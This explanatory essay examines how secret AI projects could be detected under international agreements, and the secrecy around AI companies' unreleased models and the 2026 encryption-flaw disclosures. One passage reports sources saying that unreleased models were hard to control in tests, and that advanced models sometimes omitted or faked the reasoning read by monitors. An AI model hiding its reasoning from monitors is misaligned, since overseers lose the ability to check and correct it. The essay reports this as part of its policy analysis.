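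A secret project could break a limit and still not overtake everyone else. The AI Futures Project thinks the secret project it considers would be very slow. According to a reply posted on the authors' behalf in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The same reply gives a chance of around 10 per cent that such a project would match top human experts in every field before 2040 without being detected. Alexander reports that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

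One reader was baffled that the secret project would need more than ten years to go from automating programming to superintelligence, when AI does this in about a year in the branch where nobody slows down. The reply was that computing power is a key driver of progress.

The answer depends heavily on how research speed changes with computing power. Suppose that speed is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent *a*. With 30 times less computing power, one year's work takes 30ᵃ years, which is 30 years if *a* is 1, about 13 if it is 0.75, and five and a half if it is 0.5. The 13-year figure is close to the paper's result, although the paper's model is more complicated. A government deciding whether it could tolerate half a million hidden chips would want to know the value of *a*, which nobody has measured well.

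The formula also assumes that the secret project uses much the same methods as everyone else. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm so efficient that it makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. This is at least conceivable, because a human brain, by a common rough estimate, performs about as many operations per second as one H100. Half a million H100s might therefore be plenty for a project with the right algorithm.

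One reply is that sudden improvements of this kind, using far less computing power than usual, have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is decent evidence about the past decades, but the scenario also has AI systems at the level of top experts working for years on almost every problem. Regulators are supposed to stop them from working on this one, so the past record is reassuring only if that restriction holds.

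The critic and the AI Futures Project also disagree about secrecy. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish nearly all AI research, so that rivals and outsiders can spot anything dangerous. Because a secret project could copy published methods but not a data centre, the plan tries to hold back new algorithms and make progress by adding computing power. The critic would instead restrict publication and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know of any extremely efficient method, and each could run it secretly.

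Even without a breakthrough, the hidden chips become more dangerous over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that needs a million H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000 within seven years. Alexander concludes that once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work. He therefore wants the two governments to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

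### Counting chips instead of buildings

A data centre can look like many other things, but its chips come from only a handful of factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, includes inspections of those factories, production tracking and a register of each chip's location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have such a register, but two of the eight have no measures for finding undeclared sites.

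The supply chain makes this approach plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and only ASML sells the EUV machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they could not, governments could stop production at that factory.

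Inspectors can work out how many chips are missing by taking the number made and subtracting those installed at monitored sites and those destroyed. If a factory makes a million chips, and inspectors count 970,000 in monitored data centres and watch the destruction of 25,000 defective ones, then 5,000 are missing. The inspectors don't know where those chips are, but they know how many to look for. People who search satellite images and find nothing don't know how much they have missed.

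Tracking chips works much better for future production than for chips already made. If inspectors track all new production, a state that cheats has to rely on chips it set aside before the agreement began, and that stock ages while the monitored one grows. But the initial count of existing chips would be unreliable, because many smuggled chips are missing from current records. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Small percentage errors also matter, since 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000.

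A government that expected an agreement would have a strong reason to set chips aside beforehand, as China does in the AI Futures Project's estimate. Treaty inspectors would arrive too late to see this happen. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing, which would not need another government's consent.

Accounting would also miss a secret chip factory, as it missed Iraq's undeclared calutrons. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The slow progress of the Shenzhen lithography project supports their view for now. They expect secret factories to become more feasible if less advanced chips become good enough to be dangerous. Their analysis leaves out ordinary processors and the graphics chips in gaming computers.

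### Training spread over many sites

Developers have usually trained a large model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods let groups of chips in different places work separately and combine their results only occasionally. If these methods work well enough, a state could divide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 sites of 1,000, each with cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel.

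Finding such sites from outside would be very hard. Koopmanschap and Barten's sources imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least a megawatt, about the power of one of these sites. Electricity records might narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and bitcoin mines also draw steady power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Investigators would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a project could block.

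Dividing the project among many sites creates more opportunities for discovery. Suppose each small site has a 2 per cent chance per year of being discovered, independently of the others. The chance that investigators find at least one of 100 sites in a year is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. This probably overstates their chances, since a state would hide all the sites in much the same way and a method that misses one might miss them all. Finding one site would still leave 99,000 H100-equivalents running, but it could prove that the state was cheating, which may be all that other governments need to act.

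Chip accounting is a better response because it can show that chips are missing whatever the size of the site that holds them. This is also why the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100s makes some sense, even though satellites could not detect so few chips. The aim is to register the chips before anyone can scatter them. To find chips that were never registered, investigators would still depend largely on people who knew about them.

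### Watching the researchers

Of the eight proposals, five would protect whistleblowers, four would use interviews or spies, and only two would monitor where AI researchers work. This seems lopsided, given how often defectors and other insiders exposed the earlier programmes.

The cash and amnesty in *AI 2040* would give even people who only sold or stored the chips a reason to come forward. But a small site has few potential whistleblowers, and compartmentalisation would leave even fewer. An engineer may keep servers running without knowing that they are training a banned model, much like the Soviet scientists whose work on defences against disease hid a weapons programme.

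Interviews have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project expects much better lie detectors by 2040, and gives them as one reason governments in its scenario could eventually be confident that no secret project existed. A lie detector might help with the few managers who know the whole plan, but it would not help with an engineer who has been misled.

Watching individual experts looks more promising while there are few of them. The treaty proposal puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and reports a common belief that only a few hundred are critical. The MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important stopped work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Inspectors could try to find out where those people were and what they were doing. British intelligence drew the right conclusion about the German bomb partly because it could follow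 Werner Heisenberg's movements. But the recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names, and a state could train new experts who were unknown abroad.

Researchers matter even more if an agreement restricts research itself, as the MIRI treaty would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, lists ways to verify such limits. Tracking chips is of limited help because, according to early work that the MIRI researcher cites, developers tested about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. Two ordinary AI servers hold that many chips and would fit in a cupboard.

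The treaty's drafters suggest placing auditors inside the companies that used to do the research. An AI company might switch to building products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors checking that it did nothing else. Each nuclear power station in the United States already has at least two resident government inspectors.

The drafters would also keep a list of approved training methods. Anyone using more than 10²² FLOP, which would take a cluster of 16 H100s about 18 days, would have to show inspectors the code, and an unapproved method would be evidence of banned research. Someone could still try an idea on a small scale, but many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and testing the idea on a large model would require hidden chips.

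All this assumes that people do the research. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about an even chance of AI automating the whole process by the end of 2028. A state could then replace much of its research staff with software, leaving fewer people who might defect or be noticed missing from conferences. Inspectors would have to rely more on the chips, and the MIRI researcher gives this as a main reason for reaching an agreement early.

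### How much doubt is acceptable?

None of these methods can guarantee that a state has no secret project, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. They faced the same decision when they tried to ban nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963.

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, East and West, met in Geneva and agreed that 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could detect and identify most nuclear tests down to about five kilotonnes, a third of the Hiroshima bomb. Test-ban negotiations began that autumn. The Americans soon announced that new underground tests had produced weaker signals than expected, so more earthquakes would be hard to tell apart from bombs. Then an American physicist calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavity.

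Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, so the two sides argued about how many visits to allow each year. The Americans lowered their demand from 20 to seven. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered two or three.

Seismology could not show which number was right. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests. Inspectors who visited seven tremors at random would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one test, or a 20 per cent chance if they visited only three. A government might accept either number of visits if it thought a few small tests would make little military difference, because the risk of being caught would deter most cheating, but it would reject both if it expected the other side to gain a decisive weapon.

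Writers on hidden AI projects differ in much the same way. The AI Futures Project would tolerate hundreds of thousands of hidden chips because it expects them to achieve little for a decade. It worries more about the agreement itself, which it gives around a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly weakening before 2040, five times the chance it gives a secret project. The MIRI researcher thinks that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would insist on much more intrusive inspections, and would be prepared to destroy the computers of a country that refused them. The researcher also discusses letting an international body run a supervised project with as many chips as a cheating state might have, to learn what it could do, but worries that this might create the danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

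Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a divided panel of experts. In the scenario, the two presidents can settle such a dispute only by bargaining and threatening each other. A reply from the project's side says that the team debated how much structure to impose, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a state has less to fear from being caught if it expects a long argument about the evidence.

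In 1963 the negotiators gave up trying to agree on a number of inspection visits and banned only the tests that each side could detect without inspectors, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. An AI agreement could make the same compromise by banning only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but every smaller run would remain legal. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10,000 hidden chips eight years.

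## AI systems and discoveries that companies keep secret

Anyone can buy a satellite image of the Texas data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The image shows roughly how much power the site uses, but nothing about the models inside. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep secret what their newest models can do and what those models have discovered, though they do not hide their own existence, their largest data centres or their aim of building very capable AI. This secrecy breaks no agreement, unlike a hidden AI project that violates a treaty, and a company can have good reasons for it, such as keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals.

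### Models that only employees can use

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on the news site Axios on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

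An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed the gap between public and internal models.

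Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. According to Mills, unreleased models were also behind a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models may be able to do more than these cases show.

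Outsiders still cannot tell how many such models exist, how far ahead they are, what employees use them for or what went wrong in the tests. The companies themselves may underestimate what their models can do. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes left this reasoning out or produced a misleading version that satisfied the monitors.

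### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, eleven days after the Axios report, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described one discovery made by their unreleased models. They said that their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the encryption methods used across the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

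The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They published plans to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years early, and to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot calculate the detection lag.

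On 30 November the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the fields he reportedly listed: integer factorisation, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability. Chen asked his staff to stop the research itself, whereas American physicists in 1940 had withheld their papers on fission but continued their research. The leaked list showed outsiders which fields worried OpenAI.

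On 2 December the NSA, America's code-breaking agency, and two other government cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

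The mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Yet both messages could be true. The NSA's advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If information must stay secret for ten years, an attack that becomes practical in five is a reason to change the encryption now.

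### Working out which codes were weak

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA named no broken algorithm but told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, but he thought that RSA, the other main method, might be adequate for a while.

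In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer takes a fixed point on a curve and adds it to itself *k* times, using a special rule for addition. The number *k* is the private key, and the resulting point is the public key. Computing the public key from *k* is easy, but recovering *k* from the public key is extremely hard. For P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, the best published methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

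Several clues supported Valsorda's inference. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Google's Chrome team said that from March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organisations that vouch for websites. But another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own approved list a decade earlier, so leaving it out again proved little. Schneier's tip may not have been independent evidence either, because outsiders can't tell whether his source had seen the findings or was repeating other people's guesses.

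The clues about RSA conflicted. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. But two sources told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the version used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Prince may just have been giving cautious advice.

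Even if the break were confirmed, the most important question would remain whether an attacker could use it, because cryptographers call a code broken if any method needs far fewer steps than expected. Suppose an attacker can perform a billion billion steps a second. Recovering a key in 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 11 trillion years. A new method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major result, but it would still take 40,000 years. One that needed 2⁶⁴ would take 18 seconds. Nothing published shows how many steps the discovered method needs.

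A mathematical discovery needs no new building and leaves no particles, so the usual signs of a secret programme were missing. People instead found clues in the precautions taken by those who knew about it. To repair a weakness, companies have to tell thousands of engineers what to replace and how soon, and outsiders can learn something from each new deadline. Doing nothing would have kept the secret better, but it would have left everyone exposed if someone else found the same weakness.

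In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies reported them. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and outsiders know little about what its codebreakers have achieved since the Second World War. Only people with access to classified information could answer the question. Soghoian understands that those who know the details of the new findings have had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

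### Who controls the research?

The government's role in keeping the findings secret is disputed. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If the discovery prompted that pause, Anthropic kept it from the public for at least a month, and probably longer.

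The sources also said that the NSA was considering further rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

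On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their joint statement, the companies acknowledged close consultation over disclosure but did not mention a pause, which leaves the question open. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when" in this field. His comment makes some government direction likely, whether or not anyone made a formal request.

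Soghoian told Reuters that such restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the American lead is the same in cryptography research as in AI generally, the pause would use up about two thirds of it. A short pause still makes sense if defenders use the time to replace weak codes, but a long one mainly helps whoever has not paused.

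The American government has tried to restrict cryptography before. In the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication, much as Gregory Breit's committee had reviewed papers on fission. In the 1990s exporters of strong encryption software needed a licence. The engineer Phil Karn showed that he could export a book containing encryption code without a licence, but needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the export rules in 2000.

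### What California and New York require

Two American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose some of their safety work. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. They must also publish a report on each new model they release. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act also requires published frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for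 a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public has no right to see these summaries or the individual incident reports, so state officials may know more about internal models than the public does. Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

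SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, so it would not have helped an employee who spoke to Axios. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, so whistleblowers must rely on New York's general employment law.

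Neither law requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists, how capable it is or what it has discovered. Discovering a mathematical weakness in encryption is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. That term covers events such as deaths from a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A company could comply with both laws while keeping secret a model far ahead of anything on sale.

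### A secret national AI project

Some writers want the American government to take charge of the most advanced AI work. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that it would do so by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site. He argued that AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Because the recommendation was public, the existence of such a programme could hardly be a deep secret.

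The size of a secret AI programme would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be about $122 billion. If each H100-equivalent cost $30,000, including its share of the building and power supply, that would buy about four million, equal to roughly a fifth of the world's frontier AI chips. If each used as much power as one at Amazon's New Carlisle site, together they would need about 5,200 megawatts, or five sites of that size.

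The government could avoid building new sites by taking over existing ones. The satellite images would barely change, and neighbours would see the same fans and substations. The researchers and suppliers would be harder to hide, because there are few of them and many of the researchers publish papers and speak at conferences. If several hundred well-known researchers went silent at once, foreign analysts would notice, just as Georgii Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Chip suppliers would also see a large customer's orders change.

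Security clearances would also create difficulty because American AI companies employ foreign experts. Reuters noted that the NSA's proposed rules would force these companies either to seek exemptions or to restrict key research to American staff. A national project would face the same choice on a larger scale. Excluded researchers would leave with what they already knew, and some might take it to a rival country.

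Spies may also be inside the companies already. Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets to Moscow for more than two years before he reached Los Alamos, and the security there did not stop him. A project that recruited its staff from today's companies could bring existing agents in with them. Aschenbrenner is right that tighter security would make new thefts harder, but it could not recover what agents had already taken. A stolen finished model is also more useful than a stolen bomb design, because a thief needs only enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor.

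The most direct safety objection to secrecy is that it removes outside checks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would have too few experts to catch dangerous mistakes and would give a handful of people enormous power. Employees who now talk to reporters about uncontrollable models could face prosecution if the same models were classified. Compartmentalisation would increase the danger if it prevented the people testing a model from discussing their results with those training it.

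Secrecy can still be justified for particular findings. Publishing a practical attack on P-256 before websites had replaced it would help criminals more than it would help independent researchers. This justifies withholding the method for a time, but not hiding the existence or general abilities of the model that found it. The government could also brief a few legislators, as Henry Stimson did in 1944. The legislators Stimson briefed could question the bomb's cost, but they had no independent physicists to tell them whether his experts were right.
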